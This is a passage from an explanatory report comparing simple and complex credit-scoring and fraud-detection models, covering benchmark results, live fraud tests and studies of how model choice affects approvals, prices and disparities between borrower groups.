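A lender launching a new product has few past loans to learn from. To simulate this, Baesens and colleagues cut nine large datasets down to as few as 100 records. With 750 records, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673, so at that size boosted trees were barely better despite being harder to interpret. TabPFN-3 reached 0.700, presumably because of its earlier training. With 30,000 records, CatBoost reached 0.754, close to TabPFN-3's 0.763.

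Many portfolios also have a far lower default rate than the benchmark's average of 22%. In another experiment, the researchers randomly removed defaulters from six datasets until only 0.25% of the remaining borrowers were defaulters.

| Default rate | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

At the lower default rate, a portfolio of 30,000 loans has only 75 defaults. Boosted trees must divide those few cases among many branches, and they performed slightly worse than logistic regression. Accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to use a scorecard for low-risk mortgages than for subprime loans. However, the experiment simulated low-risk portfolios by deleting defaulters, and real low-risk borrowers may differ in other ways.

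### Testing on later loans

Cross-validation mixes loans from different times, so a model may learn from loans made after the ones it is tested on. Lenders can train only on past loans. A model trained on borrowers in a boom may have to score applicants in a recession, and a flexible model might have learned more short-lived patterns than a simple one.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a transformer that the digital bank Nubank built for credit decisions. The model processes a customer's transactions in order, much as a language model processes words, and is first trained to predict what comes next. Nubank then combined it with 291 ordinary variables, trained it on 203 million records, and tested it on 2 million records from a later period. The task was to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months afterwards.

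The combined model's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of LightGBM, the bank's existing model. The bank does not disclose the actual AUC, but if LightGBM's were 0.750, the combined model's would be about 0.759. The bank describes the gain as three times what a successful model update usually brings. In a longer test covering the six months after the training period, the combined model's lead stayed about the same.

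Nubank's experiments also suggest that most of the predictive power was already in the table of ordinary variables. In a smaller trial on 10 million records, a model that used only those variables scored 0.96% below the combined model, and a transformer that used only transactions scored 2.83% below it. The bank also found that prepayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases had changed the dates of earlier transactions, which leaked future information into the training records. Public datasets may contain similar leaks that outside researchers cannot trace.

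*Calibrated Credit Intelligence* (Nayak, 2026) also splits its data by time, using loans from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. Its model blends a neural network with boosted trees and reached an AUC of 0.912 on later weeks. The model's average precision, which reflects how many of the people it flags default, fell by 0.017 from the early to the late test periods, less than for the rival boosted trees and neural networks. Like Nubank's test, this one gives evidence that newer models can keep their lead over boosted trees as time passes, but it doesn't show whether boosted trees keep their lead over logistic regression.

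Revolut, a British financial technology company, reports much larger gains. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 24 billion events from 26 million customers, including card payments, transfers and use of the app. The largest model's AUC for predicting default in the first 12 months of a credit product was 12.4% higher than that of the company's specialised model. The paper gives only relative changes because Revolut considers the absolute figures commercially sensitive, but since AUC cannot exceed 1, the specialised model's must have been below 0.89. Outsiders can't tell whether a gain ten times Nubank's came from a better transformer, richer data or a weaker starting point.

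### Why rarity changes the test for fraud

Fraud is much rarer than default, and this changes which errors matter. The share of flagged payments that are truly fraudulent, called precision, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, r is the share of frauds the detector catches, and f is the share of honest payments it wrongly flags. The detector described earlier, which raises 9,990 false alarms for 800 frauds caught (r = 80%, f = 1%, π = 0.1%), has a precision of 7.4%.

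A bank could improve this detector by raising r or lowering f. Raising r from 80% to 90% would catch another 100 frauds, but the detector would still flag 9,990 honest customers. Halving f to 0.5% would flag 4,995 fewer honest customers and raise precision to 13.8%. For half of the flagged payments to be fraudulent, f would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one honest payment in 1,250.

These differences barely change AUC. For a detector that only answers yes or no, such as a rule-based filter, AUC is the average of the share of fraud it catches (r) and the share of legitimate payments it lets through (1 − f). Halving the false alarms would therefore raise AUC only from 0.895 to 0.8975. Most readers of a benchmark table would ignore that change, but it affects almost 5,000 people per million payments.

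Accuracy is an even worse measure. In *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark on company bankruptcy, XGBoost was 99.7% accurate in one test, yet only 39% of the companies it flagged went bankrupt, and it missed 41% of all bankruptcies. Any detector with precision below 50% raises more false alarms than correct ones, so it is less accurate than a detector that never flags anything, which would be useless to a bank.

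Fraud researchers therefore prefer measures that concentrate on the riskiest payments, such as the share of frauds that fall within the top 0.5% of risk scores. The payments company Ant International compared models on 24 million artificial card payments created by IBM. A neural network called TabBERT-LSTM had a slightly higher AUC than Revolut's design, 0.987 against 0.9865. But the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores included 72% of the frauds with Revolut's design and 62% with TabBERT-LSTM. Ant International also ran a test on real customers.

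### A live test of fraud models

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three fraud models on Ant International's payment platform between June and October 2026. Two were XGBoost, which the company refits periodically, and a neural network already in use. The third was a larger new transformer with about 7 billion weights, which combines the payment's details with the histories of the user, card and device and with links between users. The company randomly assigned each payment to one of the models, so the three should have handled similar payments.

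For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without stopping any. This made the comparison unusually reliable, because the company could see which payments turned out to be fraudulent. The 0.5% of payments that XGBoost scored highest included 7.4% of the frauds, compared with 16.5% for the older neural network and 29.8% for the transformer.

From August, each model's scores affected real payments, with interventions limited to 0.5% of the total. The rate of chargebacks, which are payments reversed after the cardholder disputes them, was 28% lower with the transformer than with XGBoost, or 26% lower after an adjustment for dates. These figures are a better guide than the company's headline figure of a 38% cut in losses, which covers more of its businesses and a period that seems to include the eight weeks when no model could prevent losses.

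These results come from a company testing its own product, and Han and colleagues report only relative changes in losses. Still, random assignment and real outcomes make this stronger evidence than any offline benchmark, and the least transparent model did best by a wide margin.

The comparison favours the transformer mainly from the company's point of view, though. Every model had the same budget of interventions, so a better one caught more fraud but still stopped as many payments. The company would intervene in 5,000 of every million payments. If, for illustration, one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, XGBoost would catch about 74 frauds and disturb 4,926 honest payers, while the transformer would catch about 298 and disturb 4,702. Frauds caught would quadruple, but false alarms would fall by less than 5%.

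A company could instead use the same model to catch only as much fraud as before with a smaller budget, so that honest customers received most of the benefit. The size of the budget is a business decision.

The test also involved fixed rules. Ant International's system combines the model's score with whatever rules are in force and must return a decision within 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part. All three models ran under the same business policies, so the test gives no separate error rate for the rules. A rule-based filter has the disadvantage of a single pair of error rates, whereas a bank can lower a model's false alarms by raising the cut-off. To lower the filter's false alarms, someone has to notice that it is catching too many honest customers and rewrite its conditions.

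Other published fraud results are harder to interpret. In tests by Ostroukhov and colleagues, Revolut's largest model improved precision by 16.7% and the share of frauds caught by 64.7%, relative to the existing model. If the existing model's precision was 10%, the new model's would be 11.7%, and 88 of every 100 people it flagged would still be innocent. It would also raise about 40% more false alarms, because it catches many more frauds.

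Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) describes a transformer built from about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders, with the final month held back for testing. This is a sound design because criminals keep changing their methods. But Visa used an in-house metric to measure how well the model detects abnormal behaviour, and published only the ratio of the model's score to that of its current system. Readers cannot work out from this ratio how many cardholders the model would wrongly stop.

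### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders never see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so credit benchmarks test models only on approved applicants. The people harmed by wrongful refusals are missing from the data.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a recent missed payment. Two hundred of them convince a loan officer that it was a one-off, perhaps with a letter from an employer that never enters the database, and 5% of these go on to default. The officer refuses the other 800, of whom 25% would have defaulted. The lender's records now contain 200 people with a missed payment and 10 defaults, so a model trained on them will estimate the risk for such people at 5%. The true risk across all 1,000 is 21%. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and uses a cut-off of 10%, it will approve all 1,000, and 210 will default.

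A benchmark would not reveal this mistake, because its test records come from the same 200 approved borrowers. A prediction of 5% would look perfect on those records.

Reject inference tries to fill this gap, often by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants. If people with a certain set of recorded facts, x, had a one in five chance of approval, each approved person with those facts counts five times. This works only if

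P(default | x, approved) = P(default | x)

which means that, among people with the same recorded facts, approval must have nothing to do with the risk of default. In the example it fails. Counting the 200 borrowers five times gives 1,000 borrowers and 50 defaults, which is still 5%, because the employer's letter is missing from x.

Logistic regression and decision trees make different predictions for applicants unlike those in their training data. Logistic regression continues the trend it was fitted to, so where risk rises with debt, a model trained on debts of up to £10,000 will predict a higher risk at £20,000 and a higher one still at £30,000. A tree puts both debts in the same group as the largest debts in its training data and predicts the same risk for all of them. The records can't be used to test which prediction is better, because they include no debts that large.

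A more reliable method is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. Lending to 100 of the 800 would reveal their 25% default rate within a year or so. It would also leave about 25 people with debts they could not repay, which is one reason lenders rarely do it. Fraud teams face the same problem because they seldom learn whether a blocked payment was honest. Ant International used an equivalent method when it scored payments for eight weeks without intervening, accepting the fraud losses in order to learn which payments were fraudulent.

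Lenders' records are better than small public datasets for judging who gains from a more accurate model, and FinRegLab's 2025 study and others have used them for this. An average AUC over 14 datasets does not show whether the 48 people who avoid a wrongful refusal come mostly from groups that already have good access to credit.

### What happens after a flag

Benchmarks also don't measure how a model's answer affects the customer. If a bank texts each of the 9,990 honest payers in the fraud example and each takes a minute to reply, the false alarms take up about 167 hours of customers' time. If the bank also locks the accounts of 5% of them for three days, about 500 people lose access to their money for a combined 36,000 hours.

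Halving the detector's false alarms would cut the total time that accounts are wrongly locked from 36,000 hours to 18,000. Unlocking the accounts within three hours would cut it to 1,500, even if the detector made just as many mistakes. Only the first change would improve the detector's benchmark score, even if the detector froze benefit payments, as Bank of America's fraud filter did.

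## Studies of real loan records: who gains and who loses

Researchers study who gains and who loses when a lender moves to a more complex model by fitting a simple model and a complex one to the same records of past loans, then simulating the decisions a lender would make with each. They compare approvals, prices and defaults across groups of borrowers. No real borrower gains or loses a loan in these simulations, and the results depend partly on the lending rule the researchers choose.

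### US mortgages

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known simulation in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicting default on US mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning. In a 2020 version, they linked two sets of records covering 9.4 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013. One held application details, including each applicant's race, and the other held credit scores and repayments. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within three years, and about 0.7% of the loans did.

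The simple model was a logistic regression, or logit, with credit scores, incomes and loan-to-value ratios grouped into bands, much as in a scorecard. The complex model was a random forest. Neither used race. The logit had an AUC of 0.857 and the forest 0.863, a difference about a fifth as large as the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost in the 14-dataset benchmark.

Even a small gain in accuracy raises some people's estimated risk and lowers other people's. Fuster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. A simple model gives the same prediction to people whom a more flexible model can tell apart. If both models predict as well as their form allows, the flexible model's predictions for those people average out to the simple model's, so if it lowers the estimated risk for some of them, it must raise it for others. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, based on a 2018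 draft, the same researchers reported that the forest rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as safer than the logit had, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

### Flexibility or a stand-in for race?

One group could gain less for two reasons. Suppose an applicant's risk of default depends on how much their income changed over the past year. The risk is 1% if it stayed the same, 2% after a small rise or fall, and 5% after a large one. Group A is split evenly between people whose income fell slightly, stayed the same or rose slightly. Group B is split evenly between people whose income fell a lot, stayed the same or rose a lot. A formula with a single weight for income change cannot represent a risk that goes up in both directions, so it predicts the average, 2.7%, for everyone. A flexible model predicts each person's true risk. Switching to it lowers the predicted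 risk for everyone in group A and raises it for two-thirds of group B, although the model never uses group membership. Fuster and colleagues attribute this kind of effect to flexibility.

They call the other possibility triangulation. Suppose income change has no effect on default, but 4% of group B and 2% of group A default for reasons missing from the file. The single-weight formula predicts 3% for everyone. The flexible model predicts 4% for people with a large income change because all of them are in group B, so income change acts as a stand-in for group membership.

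A scorecard with bands could capture the curve in the first example, since the curve involves only one variable. The logit on the mortgage data already used bands, so the forest's remaining advantage came largely from combining variables.

To separate the two effects, Fuster and colleagues added each borrower's race to the logit, which raised its AUC by only 0.0004. Switching to a forest that also used race raised the AUC by another 0.0068, so race accounted for about 6% of the total gain. When they switched to the forest first and added race last, race accounted for about 9%. Across their other measures of accuracy, its share ranged from 2% to 23%, so most of the forest's advantage came from its flexibility.

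However, the test divides up the gain in accuracy, while the concern is the gap between groups. Black and Hispanic borrowers were a small part of the data, so a change that mattered a lot to them could have had little effect on overall accuracy.

Leaving race out of a simple model also removes less information about race than it seems to. Fuster and colleagues used the same loan records to predict which borrowers were Black or Hispanic. The logit had an AUC of 0.749 and the forest 0.753, so the variables in an ordinary mortgage file carry a good deal of information about race, whichever model a lender uses.

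### Why approvals widened while the price gap grew

To turn predictions into loans, Fuster and colleagues assumed that competing lenders charge the interest rate at which they just break even. For a loan of size L at interest rate R, the lender's profit in today's money is

NPV = [(1 − P)(1 + R)L + P × L̃] / (1 + ρ) − L

where P is the predicted chance of default, L̃ is what the lender recovers after a default, and ρ is its cost of funds. A higher rate brings in more money from people who repay, but it also makes default more likely. For some risky applicants no rate breaks even, and the lender refuses them.

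The table gives the results. The last two columns are interest rates relative to the market average, in percentage points.

| Group | Approved with logit | Approved with forest | Rate with logit | Rate with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

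The forest approved more people in every group, and Black applicants gained the most, 1.6 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio between Black and white applicants rose from 0.86 to 0.87. But the difference between the average interest rates that Black and white borrowers paid grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, or from about $210 to $300 a year on a $200,000 mortgage.

Both results follow from the wider spread of the forest's predictions. Among applicants near the limit, whom the logit rates as high risk, the forest can pick out safer people whom the logit refused. As in the thin-file example, extra detail helps people whom a simple model had wrongly grouped with riskier applicants. The newly approved borrowers are still risky, though, so they pay a lot. Black and Hispanic borrowers whom only the forest approved paid 1.00 point more than the market average.

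These newcomers raise their group's average rate, but they would otherwise have had no mortgage, so that part of the wider gap is hard to call a harm. The rest affects people who would have had a loan either way. Among borrowers whom both models approved, the average rate fell from 0.10 points below the market to 0.12 below for white and Asian borrowers, and rose slightly from 0.04 below to 0.03 below for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

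Rates also varied more within each group. The standard deviation rose from 0.365 to 0.461 points among Black borrowers and from 0.296 to 0.356 among white borrowers. A better estimate of risk raises the rate for a borrower whom the logit had given a rate similar to that of safer people.

The prices are less certain than the predictions because each record shows only the rate the borrower got, and lenders do not set rates at random. Fuster and colleagues therefore restricted this part of their analysis to fully documented loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage buyers, since lenders probably based those lending decisions on recorded information. They also scaled down the apparent effect of the interest rate on default, using earlier research that estimated its true effect.

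### US credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019

In its 2025 work, FinRegLab studied approvals at several cut-offs, using the records of 424,546 US consumers who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. It counted a loan as a default if, within 12 months, the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or lost the home or car that secured the loan, or if the lender wrote off the debt.

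Its logistic regression was closer to the scorecards lenders use than the one in the 14-dataset benchmark. The team divided consumers into five segments, such as people with severe past delinquencies, fitted a separate formula to each, and refined the variables by hand. The XGBoost model had 1,414 trees and could use almost everything in the credit file. On records held back from training, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8653 and XGBoost 0.8831. The difference of 0.0178 is about half the gap between CatBoost and logistic regression in the benchmark.

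FinRegLab then simulated a lender that approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a cutoff, and weighted the results to match the credit scores of new borrowers nationally. The last two columns give the share of all eventual defaulters that the lender would have approved using each model.

| Cut-off | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic regression | Defaulters approved, XGBoost |
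|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At a cut-off of 3%, typical of mainstream lenders, the more accurate model, XGBoost, mainly widened access. Its approval rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than logistic regression's, and it approved 9% fewer people who went on to default. FinRegLab estimates that a rise in approvals of this size would mean about two million more credit card accounts a year in the United States and 152,000 more mortgages. At 7%, more typical of subprime lenders, XGBoost mainly prevented over-lending. Approvals barely changed, but it approved 27 of every 100 people who went on to default, compared with 32 for logistic regression.

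The gain in approvals disappeared when FinRegLab built another pair of models from different data, a conventional credit score plus applicants' bank account records, such as income, spending and overdrafts. XGBoost approved fewer people than logistic regression at all three cut-offs, by 0.6, 1.9 and 2.4 points. It also approved fewer defaulters each time. So a more complex model does not reliably increase approvals, even for the same consumers and the same lending rule.

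### FinRegLab's results by race and income

The table returns to the models that used full credit files. The adverse impact ratios are calculated from FinRegLab's approval rates.

| Cut-off | Model | Black and Hispanic approved | White approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Logistic regression | 56.7% | 69.0% | 0.82 |
| 3% | XGBoost | 60.2% | 71.5% | 0.84 |
| 7% | Logistic regression | 76.4% | 83.8% | 0.91 |
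| 7% | XGBoost | 76.3% | 84.0% | 0.91 |

With a 3% cut-off, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised approval rates by 3.5 points for Black and Hispanic consumers and 2.5 points for white consumers. With a 7% cut-off, neither group's approval rate changed much. XGBoost also predicted more evenly across the groups, with an AUC 0.025 higher than logistic regression's for Black and Hispanic consumers and 0.015 higher for white consumers.

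The cut-off affected the ratio far more than the model did. Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost at the 3% cut-off raised the ratio by 0.02, while keeping logistic regression and loosening the cut-off to 7% raised it by 0.09. But at the looser cut-off, logistic regression approved 30% of Black and Hispanic defaulters, up from 12%, so the more equal approval rate came with many more loans that people couldn't repay. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would prefer the lender that made more of these loans.

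Switching to XGBoost can help or exclude lower-income consumers, defined as those whose bank accounts took in $51,000 or less over the year. At 3%, XGBoost raised their approval rate from 40.3% to 43.0%. At 7%, it lowered their approval rate from 62.3% to 61.4%, and the share of their defaulters it approved from 22.9% to 17.6%.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 lower-income applicants would default, which is the rate in FinRegLab's sample before weighting. At the 3% cut-off, XGBoost would approve 27 more of them, and the number of approved applicants who default would fall slightly. At the 7% cut-off, it would approve nine fewer, of whom about three would have defaulted and six would have repaid. Whether those applicants as a group are better off depends on how the harm of a bad debt compares with the harm of a wrongful refusal.

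People with recent trouble on their files gained the most in proportion. Recent trouble means a payment at least 60 days late in the past six months or a more serious event, such as a bankruptcy, in the past two years. At the 3% cut-off, logistic regression approved 8.5% of this group and XGBoost approved 13.1%. About 10% of the group defaulted, so a broad penalty for recent trouble would mostly keep out people who would not default. People with older trouble gained more in percentage points at the same cut-off, where XGBoost raised their approvals from 48.2% to 54.6%. At the 7% cut-off, however, it cut their approvals by 0.9 points.

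These results come from people who already had credit. The sample's compilers could link files only for consumers with both a bank account and a loan, and 87% of the final sample had incomes above the $51,000 line. The records included only about 3,000 people with a score but two or fewer credit accounts, though roughly a quarter of US adults have a thin file or none. The test records came from months between the training months, so the study can't show how either model would perform in a recession. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the work, and large lenders would benefit if regulators became more comfortable with machine learning, but FinRegLab did publish the results in which XGBoost reduced approvals.

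### A small European study with the opposite result

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), a single-author preprint, covers 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The author compared logistic regression with boosted trees and a neural network, and measured approvals for a disadvantaged group identified from surnames and postcode areas. The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but had a lower adverse impact ratio, at 0.58 against 0.67.

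Both ratios are well below 0.80, the warning line in a common check, so even the simple model would have failed it. Women did slightly better than men under logistic regression, with a ratio of 1.07, while applicants from one group of postcodes had a ratio of 0.77. The author also reports that adjusting the models narrowed the gaps.

However, the preprint's figures contradict each other. For logistic regression, it reports an approval gap of 5.7 percentage points and a ratio between the two approval rates of 0.67, which together imply rates of about 12% for the disadvantaged group and 17% for everyone else. It also reports that the model was right 78.5% of the time. Since 85% of borrowers repaid, a model that approved at most 17% of people would wrongly refuse most of those who repaid, and could be right about no more than a third of all borrowers.

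The predicted risks raise a similar problem, because the preprint describes the logistic regression as having good calibration although its Brier score was worse than predicting 15.2% for every applicant would give. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Logistic regression scored 0.162, and the constant prediction would score 0.129. The preprint also reports a large weight for group membership in the logistic regression while stating that group membership was not an input.

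The lender's data are private, so outsiders can't resolve these conflicts. The result deserves much less weight than the mortgage study's or FinRegLab's. The direction of the effect is plausible, since Fuster and colleagues explain how a more flexible model can lower a group's standing, but the numbers are unreliable as estimates of its size.

### Error rates and commercial scores

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021) of the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority simulated a switch from a logit to ensemble methods on the credit files of 800,000 borrowers. They found that the ensembles were more accurate. The ensembles neither amplified nor eliminated bias, judged by how accurate the predictions were for each group and how often each kind of error occurred.

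FinRegLab's figures show a similar pattern. At the 3% cut-off, logistic regression approved 11.8% of Black and Hispanic defaulters and 13.7% of white ones. XGBoost approved fewer in both groups, 10.7% and 12.7%, but the gap stayed at about two percentage points. The average interest rates of the two groups can move apart even when the gap in error rates stays the same, because error rates don't take prices into account.

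FinRegLab's literature review also describes a 2024 paper by Albanesi and Vamossy that compared a widely sold credit score with a machine-learning model built on credit bureau records. The machine-learning model was substantially more accurate, including on data from the 2008 financial crisis. It rated young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers as safer than the credit score did.

This is weaker evidence about simplicity than it appears. The machine-learning model put more weight on how much people owed, and less on length of credit history, mix of credit types and recently opened accounts. Young and low-income people often have short histories and few types of credit, so they would gain from those weights in any model, and a scorecard could also give less weight to the same three factors.

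Part of the difference may also arise because companies usually build commercial scores on older records than the ones researchers test them on. But in FinRegLab's data, a new logistic regression fitted to recent records had an AUC of 0.8653, no better than a conventional credit score's 0.8662. This makes it more likely that flexibility or a wider choice of variables explains the gains Albanesi and Vamossy found.

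### Gaps that begin in the credit file

A model can use only what is in an applicant's file, and some files are much less informative than others. One late payment barely stands out among ten accounts held over 20 years, but a store's mistake could dominate the file of someone whose only account is that store's card. Blattner and Nelson, two of the economists who tested ways to supervise complex models, measured the effect of these differences. According to FinRegLab, they linked US credit files to property and mortgage records and concluded that sparse and noisy files accounted for up to 70% of the shortfall in predictive accuracy for low-income and minority consumers, depending on the group.

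In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In both, half the people have a 2% risk of default and the other half have an 18% risk. A credit bureau marks each person's file as good or poor. The mark is right for 95% of people in group A but only 75% of those in group B, because group B's files contain less information.

| Group | Default rate among good marks | Default rate among poor marks |
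|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| B | 6.0% | 14.0% |

The lender's cut-off is a predicted risk of 5%. If its model can't distinguish thin files from thick ones, it predicts a risk of 4.4% for everyone with a good mark and approves 500 people from each group. The lender then wrongly refuses 125 low-risk people and lends to 125 high-risk people in group B, compared with 25 of each in group A. The adverse impact ratio is still 1.0, which looks perfectly fair.

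A more flexible model might give less weight to a good mark on a thin file than to one on a thick file. It would then predict 6.0% for people in group B with good marks, and the lender would refuse everyone in the group, including the 500 low-risk people. That model is more accurate, but neither model can identify those 500, because their files don't contain the information that would set them apart.

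Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better algorithm could make up for poor data. They fitted an XGBoost model to the credit files and found modest improvements in accuracy and approvals. The gaps between groups remained, and the improvements were much smaller than in simulations that repaired the data directly. Noisy files limit accuracy mainly for the people lenders have served least, unlike the randomness in repayment that makes simple models competitive, such as job losses, which limits every model's accuracy for everyone.

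Better information would then be the remedy, but the new data researchers have tried so far has helped only a little. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, with limited effect. FinRegLab added bank account records to its full-file models, which raised XGBoost's approval rate at the 3% cut-off by only about half a percentage point, both overall and for Black and Hispanic consumers. For lower-income consumers, adding the records to logistic regression cut the approval rate from 40.3% to 38.5% and the share of defaulters approved from 6.7% to 5.6%.

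FinRegLab expects bank records to matter more for people with thin credit files, who were almost absent from its sample. It estimates that 18 to 40 million US adults without a usable credit score have bank accounts that a lender could assess instead. Models that used only bank records (AUC of 0.80 for XGBoost) were less accurate than those that used credit files, but without bank records lenders often can't make any prediction for someone who has no credit file.

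### Why the results differ

| Study | Records | Models compared | Outcome measured | Result for disadvantaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | 9.4 million US mortgages | Logit and random forest | Approvals and interest rates | Approval gap narrowed slightly, price gap widened |
| FinRegLab | 424,546 US consumers | Logistic regression and XGBoost | Approvals and defaulters approved | Racial approval gap narrowed at a 3% cut-off, barely changed at 7% |
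| *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* | 20,000 Southern European applications | Logistic regression and neural network | Approvals | Gap widened, but the figures conflict |
| Bono and colleagues | 800,000 UK borrowers | Logit and ensembles | Accuracy and error rates | Bias neither grew nor disappeared |
| Albanesi and Vamossy | Credit bureau records | Commercial score and machine-learning model | Estimated risk | Most groups rated safer |
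| Blattner and Nelson | US credit files and property records | Traditional scores and XGBoost | Accuracy and approvals | Modest gains, gaps remained |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the mortgage study, the approval results favor machine learning, but the average prices count against it. FinRegLab did not simulate prices, so the gains in approvals it found could come with a wider price gap. A lender that charges every approved borrower the same rate would increase approvals without widening that gap.

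The lender's strictness also matters, partly because it changes the adverse impact ratio even when the gap in approval rates stays the same. A gap of 5.7 points gives a ratio of 0.67 if the lender approves 17% of the favoured group, as in the Southern European preprint, and 0.93 if it approves 84%. Ratios from strict and lenient lenders are therefore not comparable, even if the lenders use the same model.

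Researchers also identified groups in different ways. The mortgage records included each applicant's race. FinRegLab relied on a credit bureau's inferences about race and ethnicity, and it left Asian consumers out of the racial comparison. Mistakes in such inferences can make a gap look smaller than it is. If a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the true ratio is 0.75. But if 20% of the people labeled B really belong to A, and 5% of those labeled A really belong to B, the measured approval rates would be 79% and 64%. The ratio would then be 0.81, just above the warning line.

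Inferring ethnicity from postcodes can also overstate the gap in refusals. It is more likely to place people from poorer areas in the disadvantaged group, and lenders are more likely to refuse those people whatever their background. Some of the apparent ethnic gap in the Southern European data could therefore be a gap in income.

FinRegLab's results are more encouraging than Blattner and Nelson's, probably because the two studies looked at different borrowers. In FinRegLab's study, XGBoost cut the difference in AUC between white consumers and Black and Hispanic consumers from 0.025 to 0.014, but nearly everyone in the sample had a well-filled credit file. Blattner and Nelson concentrated on how predictions are affected by thin and noisy files, which contain the least information for a better algorithm to use.

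## Adjusting models to reduce disparities

The studies of loan records compared one simple model with one complex model, each fitted only to predict default. But a lender can change the variables, the settings or the training data, and can give the model a goal besides accuracy. A gap between groups may therefore come from the particular model the lender picked rather than from its complexity.

### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

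Model multiplicity is the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy. Semenova and colleagues hoped to find a simple model among them, and a lender can also look for one with a smaller gap between groups.

Suppose a lender has 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and 60 people in each group would default. It can build a scorecard from income, debts and length of credit history, or replace length of credit history with rent payment records.

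| | Scorecard with credit history | Scorecard with rent record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 520 of 600 | 490 of 600 |
| Group B approved | 260 of 400 | 290 of 400 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 740 | 740 |
| Approved applicants who default | 40 | 40 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The two scorecards are equally easy to read and make the same number of errors of each kind, so a lender that compared only error counts would have no reason to prefer either. But the choice determines whether 30 more creditworthy people get loans in group A or in group B.

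Small technical choices can have similar effects in more complex models. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) tested models for gender bias on a database of retail borrowers and found that the results depended strongly on hyperparameters, the settings a modeller fixes before training, such as how deep a tree may grow. A modeller who tunes these settings for accuracy alone may change how the model treats women without noticing.

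### Finding the variables responsible

Some gaps in approval rates are due to chance. If a lender approves 64 of 80 men and 12 of 20 women, the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.75, below the 0.80 warning line. But a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time even if men and women had the same underlying chance of approval, so a standard statistical test would narrowly fail to reject equal treatment. If the lender instead approves 80% of 10,000 men and 76% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.95, well above the warning line, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

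Hurlin and colleagues therefore propose formal tests to replace rules of thumb such as the 0.80 line. A lender can apply the tests to several definitions of fairness. The simplest compares approval rates. Another compares men and women within the same risk class, such as people with similar incomes, job tenure and credit histories. Others account for who repaid. Passing means only that the test did not detect a gap, which is weak reassurance if the sample is small.

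When a model fails a fairness test, the next step is to find out why. Hurlin and colleagues give every applicant the same value of one variable, rescore everyone, and repeat the test, doing this for a range of values. If the model passes at some value, that variable is a candidate cause. Some of the candidates they found were strongly correlated with gender or default, but others were only weakly correlated with either. A lender that screened out variables strongly correlated with gender would miss the second kind.

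The same step can also repair the model. The lender keeps the common value, which in a scorecard means giving everyone the same points for that variable, and doesn't refit the model. Hurlin and colleagues found that neutralising a single variable could be enough to pass the test while preserving the model's overall performance, and that this gave a better trade-off than methods that refit the model. The approach suits bank supervisors and internal validators, who usually have to work with an existing model. It disadvantages applicants whom the variable had helped, such as those with an unusually good record on it.

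Model type made some difference in these tests. Models failed the fairness tests when gender was an input. Without it, most passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. This fits the triangulation Fuster and colleagues described, in which a flexible model uses combinations of other variables as a stand-in for group membership.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Lenders in the United States had a legal reason to look for fairer models. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, quotes the official commentary that applied until July 2026. Under that commentary, a practice with a disproportionate effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless the lender had a sound business reason for it and no fairer method would have served that purpose about as well. A lender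 using the credit-history scorecard above would have had trouble defending it in court if someone produced the rent scorecard. Lawyers call a model like the rent scorecard a less discriminatory alternative.

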